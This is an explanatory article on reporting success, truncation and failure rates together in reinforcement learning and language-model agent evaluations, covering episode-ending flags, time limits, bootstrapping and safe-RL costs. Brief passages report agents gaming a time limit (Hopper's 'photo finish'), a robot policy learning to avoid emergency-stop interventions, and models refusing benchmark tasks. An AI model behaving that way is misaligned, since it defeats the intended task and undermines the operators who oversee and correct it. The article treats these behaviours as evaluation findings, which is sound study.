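# Reporting success, truncation and failure rates together in reinforcement learning evaluations

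## How can an episode end, and what does a success rate leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated street, the room around a robot) is called the environment. *Basic Usage*, the Farama Foundation's beginner's guide to the field's standard software, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent observes the situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, a number that rates what just happened. One turn of the loop is a timestep. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the reset that sets up the starting situation to whatever ends the attempt. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network so that the agent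 collects more reward.

To evaluate a trained policy, researchers stop adjusting it and run it for many new episodes. They usually report a success rate, which is the share of all evaluated episodes that meet the task's success condition. This is the main metric for Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* guide for the benchmark recommends judging agents by success rather than by the reward they earned in training. In the benchmark's multi-task version, an agent gets 50 episodes per task, and an episode counts as a success if the agent meets the condition at any step, even if it would have undone its work soon afterward.

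A success rate only separates episodes that succeeded from those that didn't. The unsuccessful episodes may include a robot that drove off a ledge, another that hit a bystander, and a third that was two metres from its goal when it reached the time limit. An engineer would fix these problems in different ways, and outside a simulator some would do much more harm than others.

### The possible endings

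*TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots that drive through crowds, clearly defines how an episode can end. An episode succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 20 seconds without contact. It ends early in a collision if the robot comes too close to a pedestrian or a wall, and the paper counts these two kinds of collision separately. If neither success nor collision occurs within 20 seconds, the episode counts as a timeout. Researchers in this area commonly take timeouts as a sign of "freezing", where the robot stops among the people and makes no progress.

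In other tasks, an episode can also end in an irreversible failure or a safety violation. An irreversible failure is an event after which the agent can no longer succeed in that episode, such as when a robot arm knocks its target cup out of reach or a walking robot falls and cannot get up. A safety violation is a breach of a stated constraint, such as a force limit or a ban on touching people. It doesn't always prevent success. A robot that brushes a pedestrian's sleeve could often still reach its goal, and the episode ends there only if the designers made contact a stopping rule. If they instead log the violation and let the robot continue, a successful episode can contain violations.

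An episode is truncated when an external limit on steps, time, tokens or money ends it. A timeout is truncation by a limit on steps or clock time. An episode can also end in an infrastructure failure, where the test equipment or software breaks for reasons the agent didn't cause. For example, the simulator may crash, a network connection may drop, or a camera on the test bench may lose power.

The name of an event does not reliably show which of these has happened. CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software, and its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* uses the word "timeout" for three different things. A route timeout stops a drive that takes too long, which is truncation. A simulation timeout stops a drive when the two halves of the software have failed to communicate for 60 seconds, which looks more like an infrastructure failure. A scenario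 timeout does not stop the drive. If a scenario has blocked the car for four minutes, the simulator applies a penalty and lets the car continue its route. A count of every "timeout" in the logs would therefore mix slow drives, lost connections and drives that may well have finished.

CARLA also treats software errors differently depending on their source. If the agent's own code raises an error, the leaderboard stops that route and moves on to the next one. If the error comes from the leaderboard or the server, the software marks the route as crashed and can run it again. This is sensible because the agent's code is part of what is being tested, while the server is not.

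### What the software records

Most research code uses a flag to detect the end of an episode. In Gymnasium, the standard interface between agents and environments, the step() function carries out one action and returns, among other things, two flags. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env* documentation, "terminated" is true when the agent has reached a terminal state of the task, "which can be positive or negative". Its examples are reaching the goal and walking into lava. "Truncated" is true when a condition outside the task, typically a time limit, has cut the episode short.

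The two flags are fairly recent. Gym, the OpenAI library from which Gymnasium descends, used to return a single flag named "done", which could mean that the agent had solved the task, that a time limit had passed, or that the physics simulation had entered an invalid state. Gym recorded time limits in a separate dictionary called "info", but many programmers never looked there. On 21 July 2022, the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that now maintains Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a popular learning algorithm). Only one handled the distinction correctly, according to the Foundation's post on the change. In the *v0.25.0 Release notes*, the Foundation calls most deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect for this reason. Version 0.25 introduced the two flags as an option, and version 0.26 made them the default in September 2022, according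 to Gym's *Release notes for v0.26.0*. By Gymnasium 1.0, in October 2024, the developers expected every environment to use the two flags and removed a tool for converting between the old and new formats, according to the *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

The developers considered less disruptive fixes, including a "done" value that would carry the extra information but still behave like a true or false value. They rejected it because old code would have kept running and silently ignored the extra information, and they wanted that code to break so that people would fix it.

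Their concern was training, where a learning algorithm should assume that a truncated episode could have continued and a terminated one could not. The two flags also help with evaluation, but they don't show whether an episode succeeded. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, define termination as any ending that depends on the state reached, whether success or failure. In Metadriverse's *Termination Conditions*, from the manual of a robot simulator, the sample configuration sets up "arrive" and "collision" as endings of the same type, both marked as something other than a timeout. A script that counted terminated episodes there would count robots that reached their goal together with robots that hit a wall.

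In some tasks, termination means failure and truncation means success. In CartPole, the standard beginner's exercise, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart and receives one point of reward for every step the pole stays up. The episode terminates when the pole falls too far, which is always a failure, and truncates at 500 steps, which is the best result an agent can get.

An episode can be truncated without timing out. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the example of a robot that goes out of bounds, although many evaluators would call that a failure. The same guide classes a time limit that belongs to the task itself as termination. An episode can also be both terminated and truncated, for instance when an agent reaches the goal on the last permitted step. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, the old interface could encode only three of the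 four combinations of these flags, so when both were true, the time-limit code had to pick one and drop the other.

So an evaluator needs at least two more entries: a success flag, which Meta-World already supplies through "info", and a stated reason for the ending. It costs almost nothing to save them while the episode runs, and it can be impossible to reconstruct them later. A record for one episode of a robot arm that should put a cup on a shelf might look like this:

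| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Episode number and random seed | 417, seed 8 |
| Terminated | true |
| Truncated | false |
| Success | false |
| Ending | irreversible failure |
| Reason | cup fell off the table at step 131 |
| Safety violations | grip force above limit at step 96 |
| Steps used, step limit | 131 of 500 |
| Infrastructure error | none |

The violation has its own line because it did not end the episode. CARLA's leaderboard writes a similar record after every route. In its published example, the status line is "Failed - Agent deviated from the route", which leaves out a red light the car had run. A separate list of infractions includes both the deviation and the red light. The record also gives the route's length and the drive's duration.

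### Why the rates sum to one

Suppose an evaluation has N episodes and an evaluator assigns exactly one ending to each. Let S be the number of successes, F the irreversible failures, V the safety violations that ended an episode, T the truncations and I the infrastructure failures. Then

S + F + V + T + I = N.

Dividing everything by N turns the counts into outcome rates, written here in small letters:

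s + f + v + t + i = 1.

The success rate s fixes the sum of the other four rates at 1 − s, but not how that sum divides among them. *DiffCVaR* (2026), which presents a method for steering a robot around moving obstacles, counts successes, collisions and timeouts, and divides each count by the total of all three. When there are only three endings, a reader who knows two of the rates can find the third by subtraction. If there is an unreported fourth ending, the subtraction gives the wrong rate. In *TASC*'s setting, for example, a reader who subtracted the success and pedestrian-collision rates from 100% would count every crash into a wall as a timeout.

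The identity holds only if the evaluation counts every episode that starts. In *RoboAware* (2026), a paper on robots that combine several skills, an episode ends when the robot completes the task, fails unrecoverably, has no admissible option left, or reaches the time horizon. Aborted episodes stay in the denominator, including those that end in software crashes. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that when a user chooses to tolerate errors in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs that fail with an error are left unscored by default, but the user can choose to score them.

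It is defensible to either include or exclude infrastructure failures when calculating the success rate, but the results differ. If 58 of 1,000 runs end in an infrastructure failure and 700 succeed, the success rate is 70.0% of all runs and 74.3% of the runs that Inspect would score. A reader can convert one figure into the other only if the report gives the number of infrastructure failures.

Repeating broken runs is probably a reasonable solution when the cause was a power cut. But UK AISI warns that if the error is really a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger, retrying gives the agent extra attempts at those inputs, which can inflate its success rate on them. The institute advises users to check afterwards whether the retried runs had different results from the rest.

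A less obvious bias arises in simulators that run thousands of copies of an environment in parallel and restart each copy as soon as its episode ends. Over a fixed period, a robot that crashes after three seconds finishes several episodes while one that runs to the time limit finishes only one, so counting every finished episode overrepresents crashes. *TASC* avoids this by running 10,000 copies for 20.8 seconds, slightly longer than the time limit, and counting only the first episode of each.

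### Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time

Consider two invented agents, A and B, that control the same robot arm. An evaluator runs each for 1,000 episodes, with no infrastructure failures.

| Ending | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Irreversible failure | 250 (25%) | 30 (3%) |
| Safety violation that ended the episode | 30 (3%) | 20 (2%) |
| Timeout | 20 (2%) | 250 (25%) |
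| Total | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |

An engineer working on agent A would start with the recordings of its 250 irreversible failures and look for the last moment at which the arm could still have succeeded. Perhaps the arm closes its gripper too early, or swings too fast with a heavy object. The remedy might be more training from the situations just before these failures, or a check that halts the arm when its grip slips. Allowing more time would barely help, because even if all 20 of A's timeouts became successes, the success rate would only reach 72%.

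For agent B, the engineer would first suspect the time limit and check what the arm was doing when those 250 episodes timed out. If it was still making steady progress, a longer limit or a faster policy could raise the success rate a lot, to at most 95%. If it was hovering over the object or repeating the same failed movement, more time wouldn't help, and the engineer should ask why it hesitates. One possibility is that training penalized mistakes so heavily that doing nothing became the safer choice. The timeout count alone can't distinguish these cases, but it identifies which recordings to check.

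A and B could easily need conflicting fixes. Making the arm move faster is reasonable to try on B but quite likely a bad idea on A. A would also create more cleanup work. If someone in a warehouse has to go and pick up broken goods after every irreversible failure, A causes 250 trips per 1,000 attempts and B causes 30.

The 70% success rate doesn't determine any of this. It leaves 300 episodes to divide among three other endings, and there are 45,451 ways to divide them, from 300 irreversible failures to 300 timeouts. The Gymnasium flags would narrow the possibilities. If a violation counts as termination, A has 980 terminated episodes and 20 truncated ones, and B has 750 and 250. But an agent with 980 terminated episodes could have succeeded in all of them or in none, so the success flag and the reason each episode ended are also needed.

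### Language-model agents on a budget

The same record-keeping applies when the agent is a language model that writes code or searches for security holes. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The commands are the actions, the outputs are the observations, and each run is an episode. A run's budget limits the time, steps, money or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) it may use.

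UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect can cap a run by clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens or cost. When a run hits a cap, Inspect still scores whatever the model has produced, "nearly always as 'incorrect'". A model stopped one command short of the answer therefore usually gets the same mark as a model that submitted a wrong answer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log has separate fields for a run's scores, an error that halted it and a limit that halted it. An evaluator who publishes only the accuracy leaves out the errors and limits.

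The rules of a test sometimes determine whether unsuccessful attempts end in failure or truncation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, describes a hacking exercise in which the agent had to find and submit a secret string, the "flag". An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, exceeded its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens in total. The agent could submit any number of wrong flags without penalty, so every unsuccessful attempt that ended under these rules was a truncation. A success rate of 40% would mean that the other 60% of attempts reached the context or token limit. In a test that allows only one submission per run, the same success rate could occur without any truncation.

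Infrastructure failures are harder to separate from the agent's own conduct in agentic coding than in robotics. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allowances of memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs with the strictest allowance and 0.5% with no cap. Most of the errors under the strictest allowance occurred because the system killed runs that briefly exceeded their memory. Tripling the specified resources cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then raised success by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the model could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a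 large set of software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. Whether such a crash is an infrastructure failure or an exhausted budget depends on whether the memory limit was a stated part of the test.

Looser limits make some of these endings rare, but evaluators still need to count them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and its maintainers report that frontier models now hit the limit rarely or never. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit it at times; it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Most of the remaining errors occur because the model refuses the task or exceeds the limit on how much text it may write. A refusal fits none of the endings that robotics needs, and by default Inspect doesn't treat it as an error and scores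 whatever the agent produced. To distinguish refusals from failed attempts, an evaluator has to give refusals their own entry under "reason".

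## Is running out of time a failure?

Whether a timeout should count against the agent depends on where the time limit comes from, even if the outcome record lists timeouts separately. If a robot has to lift a part off a conveyor belt before the belt carries it away, the deadline is part of the task, and a robot that misses it has failed. If a researcher stops a walking robot after 1,000 steps because other experiments need the computer, the researcher has interrupted the robot, so the timeout isn't a failure.

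*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) explains how training should depend on whether the time limit is part of the task. In a "time-limited" task, the agent should collect as much reward as it can before the deadline. In a "time-unlimited" task, it should learn to do well indefinitely, and the experimenter limits the length of training episodes only because frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations.

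### How the wrong reading distorts learning

Many learning algorithms maintain a value function, V(s), which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from situation s onward if it keeps following its policy. Later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the one after that by γ², and so on. V(s) is the expected value of

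r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An algorithm can't wait forever to observe this sum, so it uses a shortcut called bootstrapping. After each step it takes the reward r that the agent has just received and adds its own current estimate for the next situation, s'. It then moves V(s) towards the resulting target:

target = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s')

Here "terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 if it hasn't. After a crash the agent can collect no more reward, so the factor removes the last term and the target is r alone. If the episode stops at a time limit the experimenter imposed for convenience, more reward would have followed, so the last term has to stay. The Farama Foundation's guide to time limits gives this line as the correct code and marks as incorrect the older version, which uses "done" instead of "terminated".

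Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright and could stay upright indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. On an ordinary step the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate doesn't change. If the code treats the time limit as a terminal state, the target for the last step is only 1, even though the robot was standing just as well as on the step before.

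If every step looks the same to the robot and an episode lasts T steps, one step in T has the wrong target, and the value estimate settles at a compromise where V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V. That gives about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 steps and 34 for 50 steps. With 50-step episodes, the error has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97, so the agent gives too little weight to later rewards.

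### Agents that can see the clock

When the deadline is real, the target of 1 on the last step is correct, because no reward follows. But the agent can't tell which step is the last. Two situations that look identical may have very different values if one has 500 steps left and the other has one. Pardo and colleagues address this by including the remaining time in what the agent observes, which they call time-awareness. Control theorists had long done this, and Harada had demonstrated it in reinforcement learning in 1997, but the field had mostly overlooked it.

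The smallest example in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" has two states. The agent starts in A, where staying earns nothing. Jumping to B earns 1 point, but B has no exit, and the agent loses 1 point for every further step there. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the final step. An agent that can't observe how much time is left can't learn this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

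The next example is a grid with a goal worth 50 points in the top right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom left. Each move costs 1 point and staying put is free. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that here keeps a table with a value for each action in each cell.

| Agent | Treatment of the three-step limit | Learned behavior |
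|---|---|---|
| Standard | End of the task, but the agent can't see the time | Heads for the nearest goal, even if it can't arrive in time |
| Time-aware | End of the task, and the agent sees the time | Heads for the nearest goal if it can arrive in time, otherwise stays put |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Interruption | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

The standard agent behaves wrongly under both interpretations of the time limit. If the limit is real, the agent loses points on trips it can't finish. If the limit is only a convenience, the agent takes 20 points when it could have walked on to 50.

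A third example shows how a visible clock can change the mix of outcomes. A car is stuck in a slow queue nine slots from its exit, and the agent earns a reward only at the exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward with 80% probability but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. If the car is one slot away with plenty of time left, it should stay in the queue, because it will get there eventually. If only one step remains, staying gives a 50% chance of success and 50% of a timeout, while overtaking gives 80% success, 10% timeout and 10% collision. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a popular algorithm, and found that the time-aware agent learned to adjust its risks to the remaining time. Agents without the clock learned a fixed mix of safe and dangerous actions for each position.

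An evaluator who makes the deadline part of the task should expect fewer timeouts and perhaps more crashes. The success rate alone would show an improvement but not any increase in crashes.

Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, using 10 random seeds each. Time-awareness improved performance and stability on several tasks, and the advantage was clearest with γ = 1, where standard PPO often diverged. On Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit. This "photo finish" gained it some distance, but it would have fallen over had the simulation continued, so the behavior would suit a race but not a robot that is supposed to keep hopping.

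### Agents that the experimenter interrupts

For time-unlimited tasks, Pardo and colleagues proposed partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the V(s') term in the target when a time limit ends the episode. They tested it on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps and evaluation episodes up to a million. The bootstrapping agents clearly outperformed standard PPO, which the researchers also trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. Even with 200-step training episodes, a bootstrapping agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

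Another task had no natural ending. A ball earns 1 point for pushing a cube to a target, and the target then moves somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while evaluation episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one. This is probably the cleanest of the tests, because every training episode ended in an interruption, which the standard agent treated as the end of the task.

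The error also interferes with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. On a grid task with a 200-step limit, standard Q-learning got worse quickly as the store grew. With bootstrapping at the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the same correction with a different algorithm and physics simulator, running each experiment 10 times. The gains were largest for the robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit most easily. That fits the explanation, because a robot that falls over early never gets to the step with the wrong target.

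Bootstrapping replaces the missing part of the episode with the agent's own estimate, which may be poor for situations the agent has rarely seen. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions so that the agent explores enough to make the estimate reliable.

### Practice in 2026

Both remedies proposed by Pardo and colleagues are now standard. The Farama Foundation's guide tells programmers to bootstrap at truncations and to let the agent observe the remaining time when the time limit is inherent to the task. SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* includes a component that adds the remaining time to the agent's observations. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast GPU routines for reinforcement learning, uses a value of zero after a termination and an estimated continuation value after a truncation.

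The guide classes real deadlines as terminations, so an evaluator who counts timeouts by their "truncated" flags will miss the ones caused by real deadlines. The evaluator should therefore record "timeout" as the reason the episode ended, whichever flag the software sets.

Researchers still run into the original mistake of counting timeouts as failures. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) identified it as one reason SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, had lagged behind PPO when training thousands of simulated legged robots in parallel. Correcting the timeout flag isn't enough in such simulators, because the software immediately resets the robot and returns the first observation of the new episode. The algorithm would then bootstrap from the wrong situation, so Sabatini and colleagues store the last observation before the reset. With this and their other changes,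 SAC matched PPO on seven robots. They report the changes only in combination, so it isn't clear how much the timeout correction contributed.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes another workaround, letting training episodes run past their nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards left after n extra steps are worth at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 1 after 459 steps.

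The best label for an episode in training can differ from the right label in the results, so the training label doesn't decide how an evaluator should score the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) covers robots that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. Most evaluators would count such a stop against the robot. But when the training code treated it as a termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward contained no penalty for being stopped. The remedy was to treat these stops as truncations in training.

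Developers of language models disagree similarly about how to treat answers that reach a length limit during training. They usually penalize these answers. *DAPO* (2025) reports that this adds noise because it punishes sound reasoning for being long, and that leaving truncated answers out of the training signal improved stability and performance. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports no benefit from leaving them out. Many of the overlong answers were repetitive, and without a penalty the model kept producing them.

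The length limit seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving out truncated answers helped at short limits, but penalizing them worked better at 32,000 tokens. Presumably a tight limit cuts off a lot of sound work, while a generous one mostly cuts off answers that were unlikely to succeed. *Part I* (2025) reports that loops the model couldn't end made up a growing share of overlong answers as training progressed. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) compromises by sparing a truncated answer only if it is neither repetitive nor incorrect, which made training more stable than sparing all truncated answers or none. *Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer to bootstrapping because its system stops some runs early and substitutes a prediction of their final reward.

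### The case for counting truncation as failure

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for treating truncation as failure in an evaluation. They work for K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientists, and took the opening messages and any attached files from 178 real user sessions. Nine models from other developers attempted each request once, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three language models then judged the results. A run was a majority success if at least two of them judged that the scientist would be satisfied without any follow-up.

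Of the 1,602 runs, 1,354 stopped normally, and 47.4% of these were majority successes. Another 224 hit the limit of the model's context window, 14 ended in an error and 10 broke off while using a tool. None of these 248 runs succeeded. The researchers classed 258 transcripts as truncated. These averaged 2.18 points out of 10, compared with 6.73 for the rest.

Two models had more than half their runs truncated, so leaving out truncated runs would change the ranking. No truncated run succeeded, so a model's success rate without those runs is its overall success rate divided by the share of its runs that were not truncated.

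| Model | Truncated runs | Success rate, all runs | Success rate without truncated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 71% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 52.8% | 17% | about 36% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 64.6% | 9% | about 25% |

Muse Spark would overtake Gemini and Nemotron would draw level with it, although neither had completed any more work. The comparison would also be unfair, because Gemini's rate would cover all 178 requests and Nemotron's only 63. Those 63 were probably easier than average, since Nemotron's mean score fell from 4.87 on the shortest quarter of requests to 1.51 on the longest. An agent could even finish a few easy tasks, run out of budget on all the others and still have a success rate of 100%.

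Brueckner and colleagues conclude that evaluators should count truncation as a kind of failure rather than filter it out. Users would likely agree. In 65% of the assessments that marked a run as truncated, the judge also noted missing output files, so the scientist would often have received nothing usable.

### Inability, or a limit set too low?

The zero success rate doesn't show whether running out of time is a failure. The judges were instructed to score only the work that existed and to give no credit for what might have followed, so a run that was going well when it hit the limit was unlikely to count as a success.

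Models with larger context windows did not consistently have fewer truncated runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 both had windows of 1,048,576 tokens, but none of Gemini's runs were truncated, compared with 52.8% of Muse Spark's. Gemma 4 had the smallest window, at 262,144 tokens, and 7.9% of its runs were truncated, compared with 11.2% for Grok 4.5, which had a window of 500,000. Nemotron's window was slightly larger than Grok's, but 64.6% of its runs were truncated.

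The difference lies in how quickly the models filled their windows. About 26% of Muse Spark's tool calls failed, and the judges noted long loops of nearly identical failing commands in 30.5% of its assessments, compared with 5.1% overall. Its median run had 11 turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a median of about 40 and never ran out of room. Muse Spark's problem looks much more like an inability to manage its window than a window that was too small.

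Running out of time doesn't show that Muse Spark lacked the scientific ability to answer the requests. Software that shortened tool outputs or stopped repeated commands might have let it finish more of them. K-Bench used one harness and one attempt per request, so its results can't separate a lack of ability from the limits of the software. Experiments that give the same agent a longer budget can do so more directly.

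### Choosing between the two readings

A workable rule is to count running out of time as a failure if the time limit will also apply when the agent is used for real. In that case, the agent should be able to see how much time it has left. Otherwise, the episode is unfinished, or "censored" in statistical terms, because observation stopped before the outcome was known.

By this rule, K-Bench's truncated runs are failures of the model and harness together, because a scientist using the same combination would hit the same context limit. Hopper's 300-step training limit is an interruption. *TASC*'s 20-second limit for robots in crowds is harder to classify. Few buildings would require a robot to arrive within exactly 20 seconds, but a robot that freezes among pedestrians isn't doing its job. An evaluator who counts these timeouts as failures should explain why 20 seconds is long enough for a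 competent robot. It is also best to decide how to count timeouts before running the evaluation, since afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever way favors one's own system.

Readers may still disagree with how truncated runs are counted, and a separate truncation rate lets them apply their own view. In K-Bench, no truncated run counted as a success. A reader who regards truncation as failure can therefore use the success rate, s, unchanged. A reader who regards it as interruption knows only that the success rate would lie between s and s + t if every run had been allowed to finish, where t is the truncation rate. Both ends of that range are 25% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, while Nemotron's range runs from 9% to about 74%. Gemini therefore ranks higher if truncation is failure, but if it is interruption, these rates don't show which model is better.

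## How should an episode be classified when several things happen in it?

A delivery robot has 20 seconds to cross a crowded hall. It brushes against a person after 4 seconds, keeps driving and reaches its goal after 18. The evaluator's rule determines whether this episode counts as a success, a collision, both or neither.

| Rule | The episode counts as |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal in time is a success, and contacts go into a separate log | A success |
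| Contact ends the episode, as in *TASC* | A collision |
| Every episode that reaches the goal adds to the success rate, and every episode with a contact adds to the collision rate | Both |
| A success must be free of contact, and a collision counts only if it ended the episode | Neither |

Counting an episode as both or as neither breaks the identity by which outcome rates sum to 100%. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips and never stops for a contact:

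| | Reached the goal | Timed out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Contact | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the evaluator counts every event, the success rate is 80%, the collision rate 22% and the timeout rate 20%, for a total of 122%. If a success must be free of contact and only collisions that ended a trip count, the rates are 70%, 0% and 20%, which leaves 10% of the trips unclassified.

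### Making the rates add up

The simplest remedy is to classify each episode by the first event that ends it. If contact ends a trip, the 100 trips become 70 successes, 22 collisions and 8 timeouts. But the evaluator then can't tell the ten collision trips that would have reached the goal from the twelve that wouldn't. The result also depends heavily on the stopping conditions. If contact doesn't end a trip, the same robot has 80 successes and 20 timeouts, and the contacts don't appear in the results.

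An evaluator can instead let every trip continue and classify it afterwards using a fixed order. If collision outranks success and success outranks timeout, the result is again 70, 22 and 8. If success outranks collision, it is 80, 12 and 8. A fixed order also settles ties, which can occur because a simulator advances in steps and a robot can touch someone and arrive in the same step. But the order reflects a judgment about what matters, and here it changes the success rate by ten points. As with timeouts, the evaluator should choose it before running the evaluation.

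An evaluator loses the least information by publishing the whole table of success against violation and reporting separately how the episodes ended. Readers can then apply whatever order of precedence they prefer. The table takes more space, gives no single ranking, and may have cells with too few episodes to compare. The robot must also continue after a violation, which is fine in a simulator but hard to justify in a crowded hall.

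The total success and violation rates are not enough to work out how many episodes had both. If the success rate is s and the share of episodes with a violation is v, the share with both can lie anywhere between max(0, s + v − 1) and min(s, v). If s is 80% and v is 22%, that share is between 2% and 22%, so between 58% and 78% of episodes succeeded without a violation.

### Violations that stop the episode and violations that only add a cost

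In much of safe reinforcement learning, a violation doesn't stop the episode. The agent receives a cost alongside its reward, for example 1 for every step it spends in a forbidden area. Training then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d. Leaving out discounting, the problem is

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

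*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) follows this convention for a set of simulated robot tasks. It averages a policy's cost over 128 evaluation episodes and counts the policy as safe if the average is below 25. In some tasks, the robot incurs a fixed cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. If that cost is 1 per step, a robot that speeds for 24 steps in every episode still counts as safe.

An average also hides how violations are spread across episodes. A robot with a cost of 20 in each of 128 episodes has the same average as one with no cost in 120 episodes and a cost of 320 in the other eight. The second robot violates its constraint in only 6% of episodes, but those violations may be disastrous. Evaluators who log costs should also report the share of episodes with any violation and the size of the worst ones.

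One evaluation can include both kinds of constraint. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports success, collision and timeout rates that sum to about 100% for each method, and records a robot's intrusions on pedestrians' space separately as a cost.

A sensible rule is to end the episode after any event that would lead an operator to halt the robot in real use. If work would continue, the evaluator should log the event and let the episode run.

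### Counting safe successes

Many evaluators count the episodes that are both successful and safe. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) does this with a "goal count" and a "safe goal count". The agent walks through a simulated maze of one to three rooms and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a forbidden area. An episode ends at the goal or after 1,000 steps. The goal count includes every episode in which the agent reaches the goal, and the safe goal count includes only those with a total cost of at most 5.

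They trained each algorithm ten times for 500,000 steps. These are some of the results for two rooms, averaged over the middle half of the ten runs:

| Algorithm | Goals reached | Goals reached safely | Final reward per episode | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 10,034 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 36.7 |
| SafeDSR | 3,491 | 2,138 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| SafeDQN | 1,213 | 97.5 | −4.9 | 3.2 |
| CPPO-PID | 19 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.3 |

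PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that penalizes costs, reached the goal almost three times as often as SafeDSR, Girstl and colleagues' own method, but nearly always by walking through the forbidden area. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost in the table. Its reward was −10, which is what an agent gets for using all 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. The researchers observed that it avoided the forbidden area so strongly that it got stuck in corners. SafeDSR was the only one of the four methods that regularly did what the task required, which readers could not have learned from either the goal count or the average cost.

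The counts are an imperfect measure of a finished policy because they come from training, when agents still take random actions to explore. The number of episodes also varies between agents. In 500,000 steps, an agent that arrives in 25 steps completes 20,000 episodes, while one that always times out completes 500. Girstl and colleagues therefore also report a safe goal rate, which exceeded 60% for SafeDSR in two rooms. They tuned SafeDSR for this maze and ran most of the competing algorithms with default settings, so the size of its lead may not carry over.

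*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough numbers for a full table of success against violation. Language models act as the copilot in a simulated cockpit and handle emergencies such as engine failure in flight. The 73 tasks and 259 safety constraints come from the handbooks of two light aircraft. Some constraints forbid a control setting outright, others forbid it only in certain situations, and others require a particular state within the first few actions. The simulator carries out unsafe commands without alerting the model and records each violation, which remains on record even if the model restores the old setting. An episode ends when the model submits its work or runs out of turns.

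Twelve models attempted each task three times, for 2,628 episodes in total. The published counts imply this division:

| | No violation | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals met | 1,024 | 20 | 1,044 |
| Some goals unmet | 1,308 | 276 | 1,584 |
| Total | 2,332 | 296 | 2,628 |

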